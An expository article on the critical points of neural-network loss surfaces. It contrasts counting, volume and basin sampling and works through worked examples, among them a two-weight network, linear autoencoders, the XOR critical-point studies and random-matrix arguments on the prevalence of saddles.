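# Critical points and chaos in neural-network loss landscapes, and why uniform sampling misrepresents training

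## Critical points, and three ways to sample a loss surface

The loss surface, or loss landscape, of a neural network is its training error as a function of its weights, with the training data held fixed. Researchers have studied its shape since the 1980s, especially its critical points, where the surface is level in every direction. These points matter because training follows the slope downhill and can come to rest only where the slope is zero. When researchers list the critical points of small non-linear networks, they find that most are saddles and most of the minima fit the data badly. Yet training such networks from a random start often gives a good result. Both findings can hold because a list of critical points and a training run sample the surface in different ways.

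A network is a formula with adjustable numbers. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define its building block, the unit or neuron, as $\sigma(w^\top x + c)$. The unit multiplies its inputs $x$ by weights $w$, adds a constant $c$ (the bias), and applies a fixed function $\sigma$, the activation function, to the sum. Common choices are tanh, an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1, and ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Units between the input and the output make up the hidden layers. From here on, "weights" includes the biases, and $\theta$ stands for all of them together.

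Training means lowering the loss $L(\theta)$. For problems with numerical answers the loss is usually the squared difference between the network's output and the right answer, averaged over the training examples. Gradient descent repeats a single update,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where the gradient $\nabla L$ is the vector of first derivatives and $\eta$ is the step size. Practical training estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples each time, hence the name stochastic gradient descent. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, a smooth path whose velocity is $-\nabla L$. Theorists often work with the flow because it is easier to analyse.

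A critical point is a $\theta$ with $\nabla L(\theta) = 0$. We classify it by the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the point is a local minimum, and if all are negative, it is a local maximum. If some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The index of a critical point is the number, or sometimes the fraction, of eigenvalues that are negative.

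A critical point is degenerate if its Hessian has a zero eigenvalue, and second derivatives may then not determine its type. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, give the example $x^4/4$, whose second derivative is zero at $x = 0$ even though that point is the global minimum. The second derivative of $x^3$ is also zero there, but $x^3$ has no minimum.

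### A network with two weights

The smallest useful example is the network $f(x) = abx$. It has one input, one hidden unit with no activation function, an incoming weight $b$ and an outgoing weight $a$. With a single training example, $x = 1$ and $y = 1$, and a factor of one half for convenience, the loss is

$$L(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2.$$

*Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow* (Beneventano and Woodworth, 2025) studies a slightly more general version, chosen because weights in successive layers of a real network also multiply one another. This multiplication keeps the loss surface from being a simple bowl.

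The gradient is $\big(b(ab-1),\ a(ab-1)\big)$. It vanishes when $ab = 1$ and when $a = b = 0$, and nowhere else. The Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 2ab-1 \\ 2ab-1 & a^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At the origin this matrix has zeros on the diagonal and −1 off it, so its eigenvalues are +1 and −1. The origin is therefore a saddle of index 1, with loss 1/2. Moving away from it along $a = b$ lowers the loss, and moving away along $a = -b$ raises it. The curve $ab = 1$ is a hyperbola with one branch where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. On this curve the eigenvalues are 0 and $a^2 + b^2$, and the zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve. Every point there is degenerate, so the Hessian alone is not enough to show that it is a minimum. But the loss is never negative and equals zero on the curve, so these points are all global minima.

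### Two meanings of "bad"

People call a solution bad for two unrelated reasons. It may be a bad local minimum (also "spurious" or "sub-optimal"), whose training loss is well above the lowest attainable, or it may generalise badly, fitting the training data as well as possible but doing poorly on new data. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) classes the first problem as optimisation error, the gap between the loss an algorithm ends with and the best possible loss, and separates it from generalisation error.

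Suppose the true rule is $y = x_1$, the model is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the only training example has input $(1,1)$ and answer 1. Every pair of weights $(w_1, w_2)$ with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ has zero training loss. The pair $(1, 0)$ gives the correct answer for every input. The pair $(11, -10)$ also has zero training loss, but for the input $(1,0)$ it outputs 11 when the answer is 1. The model is over-parameterised, meaning it has more weights than it needs to fit the data exactly, as large networks often do. Beneventano and Woodworth write that typical minimisers of such problems generalise poorly while those that stochastic gradient descent finds usually generalise well, but they state this as background and do not test it.

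The two-weight network has no bad local minimum, and every point on $ab = 1$ computes the same function, $f(x) = x$, so all of them do equally well on new data. Its only undesirable critical point is the saddle.

### Why critical points come in classes

Different weights can produce the same function, and so a critical point usually comes with copies. Take one hidden layer of $n$ tanh units,

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \tanh(w_i^\top x + c_i) + s.$$

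Reordering the units in the sum doesn't change the output, which gives $n!$ equivalent arrangements. Since $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, flipping the signs of all of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the output either, which gives another factor of $2^n$. Together, these symmetries give $2^n n!$ equivalent settings of the weights, or 8 for two units and about 3.7 billion for ten.

Reorderings and sign flips preserve distances in weight space and leave the loss unchanged. Every copy of a critical point is therefore a critical point with the same loss and Hessian eigenvalues. Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993) observed in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces* that all copies of an optimum lie on one sphere. An equivalence class is the set of all critical points that these symmetries map to one another.

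The number $2^n n!$ is an upper limit, because some points have fewer copies. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026), in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold*, prove that a network has exactly that many when it is irreducible, which requires three things:

- no unit has incoming weights that are all zero;
- no unit has outgoing weights that are all zero;
- no two units share the same incoming weights and bias, up to a sign.

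When a condition fails, some of the moves can leave the point unchanged. In a two-unit tanh network without biases, a critical point where one unit's weights are all zero has four copies, counting itself, instead of eight. The point where every weight is zero has only one.

Conversely, two irreducible networks of this kind that compute the same function must be copies of each other, so each class of irreducible critical points corresponds to exactly one function. Fefferman and Markel proved a similar result in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* for tanh networks with any number of layers, under conditions that almost all weights satisfy.

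ReLU units have a different symmetry. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number $k$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $k$ doesn't change the network's function. Because $k$ varies continuously, the equivalent parameter settings form a continuous family. More generally, discrete symmetries replicate a minimum, while continuous ones stretch it into a connected set (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*). ReLU symmetries are also more complicated than tanh symmetries, because some ReLU networks have symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023, *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*).

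The two-weight network has no activation function, so $k$ can be any non-zero number. Rescaling $(1,1)$ to $(k, 1/k)$ therefore covers both branches of $ab = 1$, and the network has exactly two classes of critical points, the saddle and the curve.

Rescaling, unlike reordering, distorts distances. The curvature across the valley is $a^2 + b^2$, which is 2 at $(1,1)$ and about 100 at $(10, 0.1)$, although both points represent the same function. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) concludes that such symmetries make raw distance and flatness in weight space hard to interpret. Any definition of "uniform" based on distance in weight space has the same problem.

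Making a network slightly wider can also reduce the number of separate minima to one. In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) start from a network with just enough units to fit the data perfectly. Its perfect fits are isolated points that differ only in the order of their units. Adding one unit to each layer joins all these points into a single connected set.

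### Counting, volume and basins

The claims "most critical points are saddles" and "most weights fit badly" both depend on the rule for drawing random points. "Uniform sampling" could refer to any of the three rules below, so the phrase is ambiguous unless the writer names the measure.

The counting measure gives every critical point, or every equivalence class of critical points, the same weight. The two-weight network has two classes, so a draw is equally likely to be the saddle or a global minimum. If we counted points instead, there would be one saddle and infinitely many minima, and the saddle's share would vanish. In the two-unit tanh network without biases, the relative weight of an irreducible critical point and the all-zero point is 1:1 if we count classes and 8:1 if we count points. Neither version accounts for the volume around a point or whether training ever goes there.

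The volume measure draws weights from a uniform or Gaussian distribution and does not train them. A draw of this kind has no chance of landing exactly on the curve $ab = 1$, so the sensible thing to ask is how often the loss comes out small. Draw $(a,b)$ uniformly from the square $[-2,2]^2$ and take 0.01 as the cut-off. The loss is below 0.01 when $|ab - 1| < \sqrt{0.02} \approx 0.1414$, that is, when $ab$ lies between 0.8586 and 1.1414. In the quarter of the square where both weights are positive, the region with $ab \le t$ has area

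$$A(t) = t + \int_{t/2}^{2} \frac{t}{a}\,da = t\left(1 + \ln\frac{4}{t}\right).$$

The first term covers values of $a$ below $t/2$, where $b$ can be as large as 2. The strip then has area $A(1.1414) - A(0.8586) \approx 2.573 - 2.180 = 0.393$. The strip in the quarter where both weights are negative has the same area, so the total is 0.786 out of 16, or about 4.9%.

A typical draw has a high loss. The average over the square is 25/18, about 1.39, and about 58% of draws have a higher loss than the saddle. These figures also depend on the size of the square. On $[-10,10]^2$, the share of draws with loss below 0.01 drops to about 0.65%, though the network and the data are the same.

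As the loss threshold tightens, the share of volume below it shrinks more slowly around degenerate minima. Around a non-degenerate minimum in $d$ dimensions, the volume with loss within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks like $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, while around a degenerate one it shrinks like $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$ with a smaller exponent $\lambda$, apart from a possible logarithmic factor (reviewed in Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025, *From Global to Local*). The curve $ab = 1$ has $\lambda = 1/2$, compared with 1 for an isolated bowl in two dimensions. Lowering the threshold from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore reduces the curve's share tenfold, to about 0.49%, but would reduce the bowl's share a hundredfold. Volume sampling therefore favours degenerate minima at small thresholds.

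The basin measure is the probability that training from a random start ends at a given minimum or region. For the two-weight network one can work it out by hand. Gradient flow obeys

$$\dot a = b(1-ab), \qquad \dot b = a(1-ab),$$

where the dot marks the rate of change in time. Adding the equations gives a rate of $(1-ab)(a+b)$ for $a+b$, so a path never crosses the line $a = -b$. Multiplying the first by $2a$ and the second by $2b$ shows that $a^2$ and $b^2$ change at the same rate, so the difference $q = a^2 - b^2$ stays constant. Each path is stuck on one hyperbola, and on each side of the line $a=-b$ that hyperbola meets the curve $ab = 1$ exactly once, at

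$$a^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(q + \sqrt{q^2+4}\right), \qquad b = \frac{1}{a}.$$

On the line itself, the equation reduces to $\dot a = -a(1 + a^2)$, and the path converges to the saddle. Beneventano and Woodworth prove that gradient flow reaches a global minimum from every start off that line, and similar theorems exist for much larger networks. A line has no area, so a uniform draw from the square lands on it with probability zero. The saddle therefore has basin measure zero, although it accounts for half the draws under the counting measure. Only 4.9% of starting points fit well before training, but nearly all starting points end in a perfect fit.

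A basin measure depends on the training method as well as on the distribution of starts. From $(2, -1)$, where $q = 3$, gradient flow ends at about $(1.82, 0.55)$. Gradient descent does not conserve $q$. Beneventano and Woodworth show that each step multiplies it by $1 - \eta^2(ab-1)^2$, so with $\eta = 0.1$ the first step from the same start reduces $q$ from 3 to 2.73. Gradient descent ends near $(1.71, 0.59)$, a slightly flatter point on the curve. Both points give the same function here, but in a larger network it can matter which perfect fit training reaches.

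Chemical physicists have long had to distinguish the volume of basins from the number of minima. *Perspective* (2017), a survey that brings energy-landscape methods from chemical physics to machine learning, notes that the volume of a minimum's basin determines the chance that descent from a random start finds it. The survey also describes how to count minima by dividing the total volume by the average basin volume. This average must weight every minimum equally, but random starts find large basins more often. Suppose a surface has two minima whose basins fill 90% and 10% of the space. The true average is 50%, which gives the correct count of two. Random starts find the large basin 90% of the time, so the average over the basins they find is 82%, which gives a count of about 1.2.

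## Small networks whose critical points have been counted

For a few small networks, researchers have listed all or nearly all of the critical points. With such a list, we can calculate exactly what sampling uniformly from it would give. For one network, a formula gives the whole list without a computer search.

### The linear autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. A linear autoencoder has no activation functions. With $n$ inputs, $p$ hidden units and $n$ outputs, it computes $ABx$, where $B$ holds the weights into the hidden layer and $A$ the weights out of it. If $p$ is smaller than $n$, the hidden layer is a bottleneck and some of the input is lost. *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (Baldi and Hornik, 1989) describes every critical point of this network under squared-error loss.

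Take data centred on zero, and let $\Sigma$ be their covariance matrix. Its eigenvectors are the data's principal directions, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. Assume that these variances are positive and all different. Now fix $A$, with independent columns, and vary only $B$. The loss is then a simple bowl with its bottom at $B = (A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$. The gradient can vanish only if $B$ has this value, which makes the whole network

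$$AB = A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top = P,$$

the orthogonal projection onto the subspace that the columns of $A$ span. Setting the derivatives with respect to $A$ to zero as well gives the condition $P\Sigma = \Sigma P$. A projection satisfies this only if principal directions span its subspace. So each of these critical points keeps some set $I$ of $p$ principal directions and discards the rest, and its loss per example is the discarded variance,

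$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i - \sum_{i\in I}\lambda_i .$$

The best set contains the $p$ directions with the largest variances. Any other set keeps some direction $u_j$ but discards a direction $u_k$ with more variance. Tilting $u_j$ slightly towards $u_k$, to $(u_j + \varepsilon u_k)/\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}$, lowers the loss by $\varepsilon^2(\lambda_k-\lambda_j)/(1+\varepsilon^2)$ however small $\varepsilon$ is, so the point is not a minimum. The loss rises when $B$ alone changes, so the point is not a maximum either and must be a saddle. Baldi and Hornik show that critical points that keep fewer than $p$ directions, leaving part of the hidden layer idle, are also saddles.

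Counting the critical points now means counting the ways to choose at most $p$ directions out of $n$. Frye, Wadia and colleagues (2019), in *Numerically Recovering the Critical Points of a Deep Linear Autoencoder*, did this for a network with 16 inputs, 4 hidden units and 16 outputs, in order to test search algorithms against a known answer:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{4}\binom{16}{i} = 1+16+120+560+1820 = 2517.$$

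One of these classes consists of global minima and the other 2,516 consist of saddles. Each class except the all-zero point contains infinitely many points, because replacing $A$ by $AC$ and $B$ by $C^{-1}B$, for any invertible $p\times p$ matrix $C$, leaves the function unchanged. For the two-weight network of the previous section, $n=p=1$ and the formula gives two classes, the saddle and the curve of global minima.

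Frye and colleagues used data whose variances along the 16 directions were evenly spaced from 1 to 16, for a total of 136. The minimum keeps $16+15+14+13=58$ of this variance and has a loss of 78, while the all-zero point has a loss of 136. The surface has no bad local minima, yet a uniform draw over classes of critical points has a 1 in 2,517 chance (0.04%) of picking the minimum, and its average loss is about 105.

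The saddles also differ in how easy they are to leave. The lowest saddle keeps the variances 16, 15, 14 and 12 and has a loss of 79. Only one swap lowers its loss, replacing 12 with 13. The saddle that keeps the four smallest variances has a loss of 126, and 48 swaps lower it. Baldi pointed out in a companion paper that lower saddles are harder to escape for this reason and could slow gradient descent. In the 1989 paper, Baldi and Hornik thought training was unlikely to get stuck at a saddle, especially when each update uses only one or a few examples.

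### Listing the critical points of a non-linear network

Non-linear networks have no such formula, so researchers have to find their critical points numerically. A common test is XOR, the "exclusive or" function, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Two hidden units are enough to compute it, but a single unit is not, because a unit divides the plane of inputs with a straight line, and no straight line separates the two true cases from the two false ones.

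In the mid-1990s Coetzee and Stonick, in *488 Solutions to the XOR Problem*, tried to list all the critical points of such a network. It had two hidden tanh units and a tanh output. The inputs were $\pm1$, and the targets were 0.8 for true and −0.8 for false. To the squared error they added a penalty on large weights, which is one form of regularisation:

$$L_\mu(\theta) = L(\theta) + \mu\lVert\theta\rVert^2, \qquad \mu = 0.05.$$

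In the two-weight network, such a penalty makes the gradient vanish only at the origin and at $a=b=\pm\sqrt{1-2\mu}$, which is about ±0.95 for $\mu=0.05$. The curve of minima shrinks to two isolated points, and flipping both signs turns one into the other. Isolated points can be listed, but the list then describes the penalised loss, and a strong penalty can make that loss very different from the original. At $\mu = 1/2$ the two minima merge with the saddle at the origin, and for larger $\mu$ the only critical point is a minimum there.

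Coetzee and Stonick used a homotopy method, which starts from an equation with a known solution and deforms it gradually into the equation of interest. Theirs was

$$h(\theta,\tau) = (1-\tau)(\theta-\theta_0) + \tau\,\nabla L_\mu(\theta) = 0.$$

1. At $\tau = 0$ the equation has one solution, the starting point $\theta_0$, which the user picks at random.
2. Increase $\tau$ a little. The old solution is now slightly off, and a numerical correction moves it to a nearby point that solves the new equation.
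3. Repeat until $\tau=1$. The first term has now gone, so the solution is a critical point of $L_\mu$.
4. Keep following the path beyond $\tau = 1$. It may turn back and cross $\tau=1$ again, and every crossing is another critical point.

This continuously deforms a quadratic bowl centred on $\theta_0$ into the network's loss surface. Coetzee and Stonick prove that for almost every choice of $\theta_0$ the path stays bounded up to $\tau=1$ and reaches at least one critical point. Beyond that point, paths typically diverge to infinity after crossing $\tau=1$ only a few times. A second homotopy, on a closed and bounded space where paths cannot diverge, therefore carries the search from one path to another. Because the method solves only for a zero gradient, it finds saddles as readily as minima.

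### What the XOR list contains

The two-stage method, run from 250 random starts, found 61 equivalence classes, of which 17 are minima and 44 are saddles. Three other algorithms, run from the same starts, found no others. One of them, conjugate gradient, is a descent method that can find only minima, and it found the same 17. This agreement is good evidence that the list of minima is nearly complete.

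Only 4 of the 17 minima classify all four inputs correctly. The other 13 get just two right, no better than guessing. Of the saddles, 20 get three right, 24 get two right and none gets all four. A uniform draw over the 61 classes therefore gives

- a saddle 72% of the time (44 of 61);
- a minimum that misclassifies 21% of the time (13 of 61);
- a minimum that solves XOR 7% of the time (4 of 61).

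The 488 in the title is 61 times 8, which assumes that each of the 61 classes has all eight copies. The all-zero point is a critical point of this loss and has only one copy, so if it is among the 61, the total is at most 481.

Descent from a random start sometimes fails on this network. Conjugate gradient found all 17 minima in 250 runs, so at least one run ended at each of the 13 bad minima. At least 5% of the runs therefore ended at a solution that misclassifies.

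The second task, which Coetzee and Stonick call the Yin-Yang problem, has 45 points in the plane in two interlocking classes. They used five hidden units, apparently the fewest that can separate the classes. The search found 1,722 critical points that are distinct up to symmetry, of which 28 are minima and 1,694 are saddles, so a uniform draw gives a saddle 98% of the time. Each has $2^5\,5! = 3840$ symmetric copies, for a total of about 6.6 million critical points. Only two minima, about 0.1% of the 1,722, classify every data point correctly, as do three saddles. But the bad minima are much less bad than in the first task, since 26 of the 28 minima classify at least 43 of the 45 data points correctly.

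The Yin-Yang list is incomplete. When Coetzee and Stonick stopped the two-stage method after several weeks, it had used only ten starting points and was still finding new solutions. They give the number of saddles as a lower bound. They believe the count of 28 minima is accurate because they checked it with conjugate gradient, but this check is less convincing than it was for XOR. Conjugate gradient found only 14 of the 28 in 100 runs, and the two homotopy methods found 15 and 12. The small overlap among these three lists suggests that more minima remain to be found.

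### Wider networks for XOR

XOR needs at least two hidden units. In *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks*, Mehta, Zhao and colleagues (2018) varied the number from one to six. Their network has two outputs, which a softmax function turns into probabilities for "true" and "false". They also changed the loss to the cross-entropy (the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the right answer) plus $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, with $\lambda$ between $10^{-1}$ and $10^{-6}$.

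Their search uses tools from chemical physics, where co-author David Wales studies the energy landscapes of molecules. Basin-hopping starts at a minimum, changes the weights at random, descends to a new minimum, and accepts or rejects it according to the change in loss. A second program looks for saddles of index 1 between pairs of minima. These saddles are called "transition states", and the lowest paths between minima cross them. The search doesn't look for saddles of higher index, so its ratio of saddles to minima can't be compared with Coetzee and Stonick's.

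At $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, networks with one or two hidden units have minima that fail to fit the data. With three or more units, every minimum except the one where all the weights are zero fits all four inputs. Adding one unit also shrinks the differences in loss between minima so much that Mehta and colleagues had to change the scale of their plots by a factor of 5,000.

The all-zero point was a bad minimum for every width and every $\lambda$ they tried. The curvature that could make this point a saddle depends on the correlation between the inputs and the errors. In XOR neither input alone is correlated with the answer, so this curvature is zero. The penalty adds a curvature of $2\lambda$ in every direction, so any positive $\lambda$ makes the point a local minimum. In the two-weight network the input and the answer are correlated, so the origin stays a saddle until $\mu$ reaches 1/2.

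This minimum can be extremely shallow. In the network with one hidden unit, the nearest transition state lies about $1.4\times10^{-11}$ above it. The counting measure gives this minimum the same weight as a solution that fits the data.

Widening a network can also turn a good minimum into a saddle. XOR needs only two hidden units, so a wider network can solve it with the others left at zero. Mehta and colleagues found that this configuration is a saddle of index $N_h-2$, where $N_h$ is the number of hidden units, so it has one downhill direction for each idle unit. A draw from the list of critical points can therefore land on a saddle that solves the task.

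As the regularisation strength $\lambda$ grows, minima and transition states merge in pairs and disappear. With six hidden units, only two minima besides the all-zero one remain at $\lambda=10^{-2}$. One uses all six units, while the other uses three and sets the weights of the rest to zero. At $\lambda=10^{-6}$, every minimum except the all-zero one uses all six.

Mehta and colleagues also tested how well the minima generalise by feeding each trained network a fine grid of inputs between −0.5 and 1.5. They counted "false" as the right answer when the two inputs differed by at most 0.5. Some minima that fit the four training points gave wrong answers over whole regions of the grid. Networks with fewer active units tended to do better. XOR has only four examples, though, and the researchers chose what counted as correct elsewhere.

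### Does XOR have local minima?

Researchers argued from the 1980s to the end of the 1990s over whether small networks have bad local minima. Most meant the 2-2-1 network, which has two inputs, two hidden units and one output, with sigmoid units whose output lies between 0 and 1. Early experiments by Rumelhart and colleagues suggested that it had such minima, and Lisboa and Perantonis published five examples in 1991. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers then proved that several of the claimed minima were saddles.

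Bland (1998), in *Learning XOR*, tested all five examples numerically, using squared error without a penalty. Bland ran gradient descent from each example until it stalled, then looked for a route from there to a known solution along which the loss never rises, and found one in all five cases. From the first example, the summed squared error was still above 0.5 after 100,000 steps of gradient descent, but such routes led from there to two different solutions. Bland concluded that the surface has exactly 16 minima and that all of them solve XOR. The minima are flat-floored regions, because a sigmoid reaches 0 and 1 only when its input is infinite.

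Most of the confusion comes from infinite weights. A unit is saturated when its input is so large that its output hardly changes. According to the review by Mehta and colleagues, the 2-2-1 network has no bad local minima as long as its units are not saturated, but such minima appear when some weights are effectively infinite. Bland describes these as trenches whose floor sinks towards a bad loss value as the weights grow. Lisboa and Perantonis had replaced the targets 0 and 1 with values such as 0.1 and 0.9, which a sigmoid can reach with finite weights. Bland notes that a true minimum of their loss may correspond to an endless trench in the usual one. Bland tested their points on the usual loss, so the result does not refute their claims about their own loss.

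A penalty on the weights has a similar effect. It stops the weights from growing and so blocks any escape route that needs large weights, which probably explains many of Coetzee and Stonick's 13 bad minima. The effect is certain at the origin, where all the weights are zero. Bland found descending routes from there to all 16 solutions when there was no penalty, but by the calculation above, any penalty makes the origin a local minimum.

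| Study | Hidden units | Loss | Penalty | Bad minima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bland | 2, sigmoid | squared error | none | none |
| Coetzee and Stonick | 2, tanh | squared error | 0.05 | 13 of 17 classes |
| Mehta and colleagues | 2, tanh | cross-entropy | $10^{-6}$ | at least one besides all-zero |
| Mehta and colleagues | 3 to 6, tanh | cross-entropy | $10^{-6}$ | all-zero only |

Whether XOR has bad local minima depends on the network, the loss, and whether points at infinity are included. Results still differ when a hidden unit is added. In the 2-3-1 network, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers found a bad local minimum, while Mehta and colleagues, using a different loss, found none except the all-zero point.

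The absence of bad minima also did not make Bland's network easy to train. Bland started gradient descent from 2,744 points, one for each combination of logical functions that the three units could compute, and 85% of the runs failed to find a solution in a practical number of steps. They stalled on plateaus and in trenches, where a downhill path existed but gradient descent made almost no progress along it. Bland chose the starting points systematically, not at random, so the 85% does not measure basin volume. An experiment by Hirose and colleagues, which Bland cites, shows how much the starting distribution can matter. All runs failed with initial weights within ±0.05, none with weights within ±0.5 or ±1, and half with weights within ±5. Bland could not reproduce so strong an effect for very small weights.

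Bland also calculated the fraction of a cube of weights, by volume, in which the network computes XOR. With step units and nine weights drawn uniformly from the cube, the probability is 0.00076. About 81% of draws give a network with the same output for every input. The size of the cube doesn't matter, because multiplying all of a step unit's weights by the same positive number doesn't change its output.

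### Deeper networks and disconnectivity graphs

Larger networks have too many minima to inspect one by one, so Wales and co-workers summarise them in disconnectivity graphs. The vertical axis is the loss, and each minimum is the lower end of a branch. Two branches join at the lowest height a path must reach to get from one minimum to the other. Suppose three minima A, B and C have losses 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the lowest pass between A and B is at 0.3, and the lowest pass from C to either of them is at 0.9. The branches of A and B then join at 0.3, and C's branch joins them at 0.9.

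In a "single-funnelled" graph, the branches join one main stem that leads down to the global minimum, and the path there from a higher minimum crosses only low barriers. Ballard, Das and colleagues (2017), in *Energy landscapes for machine learning*, found this shape for a network with one hidden layer that classifies handwritten digits. Molecules with such landscapes relax easily into their most stable form, whereas a glass gets stuck because its landscape has many separate low regions with high barriers between them. The graph adds information about barriers to the counting measure, but it gives every minimum one branch whatever the size of its basin, so it doesn't show how often training reaches each minimum.

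*Perspective* gives critical-point counts for networks of different depths with about 70 weights each. The networks predict which of four stable shapes a cluster of three atoms will settle into, given two of the three distances between the atoms. All the networks below had a penalty of $\lambda = 10^{-4}$.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Training examples | Minima found | Transition states found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
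| 1 | 74 | 1,000 | 122 | 592 |
| 2 | 69 | 1,000 | 3,630 | 3,197 |
| 3 | 72 | 1,000 | 13,298 | 20,777 |
| 2 | 69 | 100 | 65,591 | 90,622 |
| 3 | 72 | 100 | 193,036 | 540,962 |

The number of minima increases greatly with more layers and with fewer examples. The figures for 100 examples are far from complete. The second row must also be incomplete, because connecting 3,630 minima requires at least 3,629 transition states.

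In the network with one hidden layer, the 122 minima hardly differ in quality. Their average score on the training data is 0.746, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, with a standard deviation of only 0.0035. On new data the average is 0.733, with an even smaller spread. But the search concentrated on minima with low loss, so it gives little information about how many poor minima exist at higher loss.

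This pattern did not hold when the researchers deliberately mislabelled half of the training examples. The number of minima rose to 394, and the spread of scores on new data more than tripled. Some minima with a higher training loss did better on new data than the lowest ones, which had partly fitted the wrong labels.

Verpoort, Lee and Wales compared loss landscapes across network depths and amounts of data in *Archetypal landscapes for deep neural networks* (2020). Shallow networks, and networks with plenty of data, have funnelled landscapes that are easy to descend. Deep networks with little data have far more minima, but these minima have similar losses and low barriers between them, unlike in a glass. Verpoort and colleagues argue that this is why ordinary training reaches a low loss even when the number of minima is enormous.

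## Why random high-dimensional functions have more saddles than minima

Saddles far outnumber minima in both of Coetzee and Stonick's lists. A common explanation is that this is true of almost any complicated function of many variables. The argument treats the loss as a random function and ignores the details of the network. Physicists and mathematicians have worked through it for several families of random functions. In the best-studied families, saddles make up nearly all the critical points overall, but minima make up nearly all of those with the lowest loss.

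### Coin flips and repelling eigenvalues

At a critical point of a function of $N$ variables, the Hessian has $N$ eigenvalues. Suppose each one is positive or negative with equal probability, independently of the others. The point is a minimum if all $N$ are positive, which happens with probability $2^{-N}$. For $N=10$ this is about one in a thousand, and for $N=100$ about one in $10^{30}$.

But the eigenvalues of a random matrix are not independent. The standard model is the Gaussian Orthogonal Ensemble (GOE), a symmetric matrix whose entries on and above the diagonal are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero, with twice as much variance on the diagonal as off it. For $N=2$, let the diagonal entries be $a$ and $b$ and the off-diagonal entry $c$. Both eigenvalues are positive when $a+b>0$ and $ab>c^2$. The variables $s=(a+b)/\sqrt2$, $t=(a-b)/\sqrt2$ and $u=\sqrt2\,c$ are independent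 with equal variances, and the condition becomes $s>\sqrt{t^2+u^2}$. This is a cone with a half-angle of 45°, which covers a fraction $(1-\cos 45^\circ)/2\approx0.146$ of all directions, so the exact probability that both eigenvalues are positive is about 0.146, compared with 0.25 from the coin-flip argument.

The gap widens quickly with $N$. The joint probability density of the eigenvalues is proportional to

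$$\exp\Big[-\tfrac12\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i^2-\sum_{i\ne j}\ln|\lambda_i-\lambda_j|\Big)\Big].$$

This is also the formula for charged particles on a line that repel one another while a spring pulls each towards zero. For large $N$ the particles settle into a semicircular density centred on zero, so half the eigenvalues are negative. Making them all positive means pushing every particle to the right of a wall at zero, against the repulsion of all the others. There are $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so the cost grows like $N^2$. Dean and Majumdar, in *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices*, calculated that the probability falls as

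$$\exp\Big[-\frac{\ln 3}{4}N^2\Big]=3^{-N^2/4}.$$

For $N=10$ the formula gives about $10^{-12}$, but it includes only the leading term. Dean and Majumdar warn of significant corrections of order $N$ in the exponent, and at $N=2$ the formula gives 1/3 instead of 0.146. Aazami and Easther had earlier fitted a similar formula to matrices of size up to 7. Extending their fit to $N=10$ gives about $4\times10^{-15}$, but Dean and Majumdar considered those matrices too small for a reliable fit. Their own simulations, with matrices up to about size 30, gave a coefficient of 0.2755 for $N^2$ in the exponent, close to the exact $(\ln 3)/4\approx0.2747$.

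### Why the lowest critical points are minima

If this probability applied at every critical point, a large random function would have almost no minima, unless its number of critical points also grew exponentially in $N^2$. According to *On the number of minima of a random polynomial*, most random polynomials of reasonable degree do have only saddles.

Many other random functions do have minima, because their Hessians are not GOE matrices. Bray and Dean (2006), in *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, studied Gaussian random fields, which are random functions whose values at any set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. In the fields they studied, the correlation between two values depends only on the distance between the points. The Hessian of such a field is a GOE matrix plus a random multiple of the identity matrix. The extra term shifts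 every eigenvalue equally and leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so it does not have to overcome their repulsion. In units where the semicircle has radius 2, the shift is a Gaussian number with variance $1/N$. All the eigenvalues are positive once the shift exceeds 2, which has a probability of about $e^{-2N}$. For $N=10$ this is $2\times10^{-9}$, far larger than the $10^{-12}$ for a GOE matrix alone.

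The shift also depends on the function's value. In a Gaussian field, the curvature in any direction is negatively correlated with the value, so where the function is low, it tends to curve upwards in every direction. Critical points with lower loss therefore tend to have fewer negative eigenvalues (a lower index).

Bray and Dean's formulas become especially simple when the covariance between the values at two points a distance $r$ apart is $N e^{-r^2/2N}$. For large $N$, the loss per dimension $\varepsilon$ at a critical point is then almost exactly minus the shift, and the fraction of negative eigenvalues is the part of the shifted semicircle that lies below zero:

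| Loss per dimension | Negative eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| −1 | 19.6% |
| −1.5 | 7.2% |
| −2 or lower | 0% |

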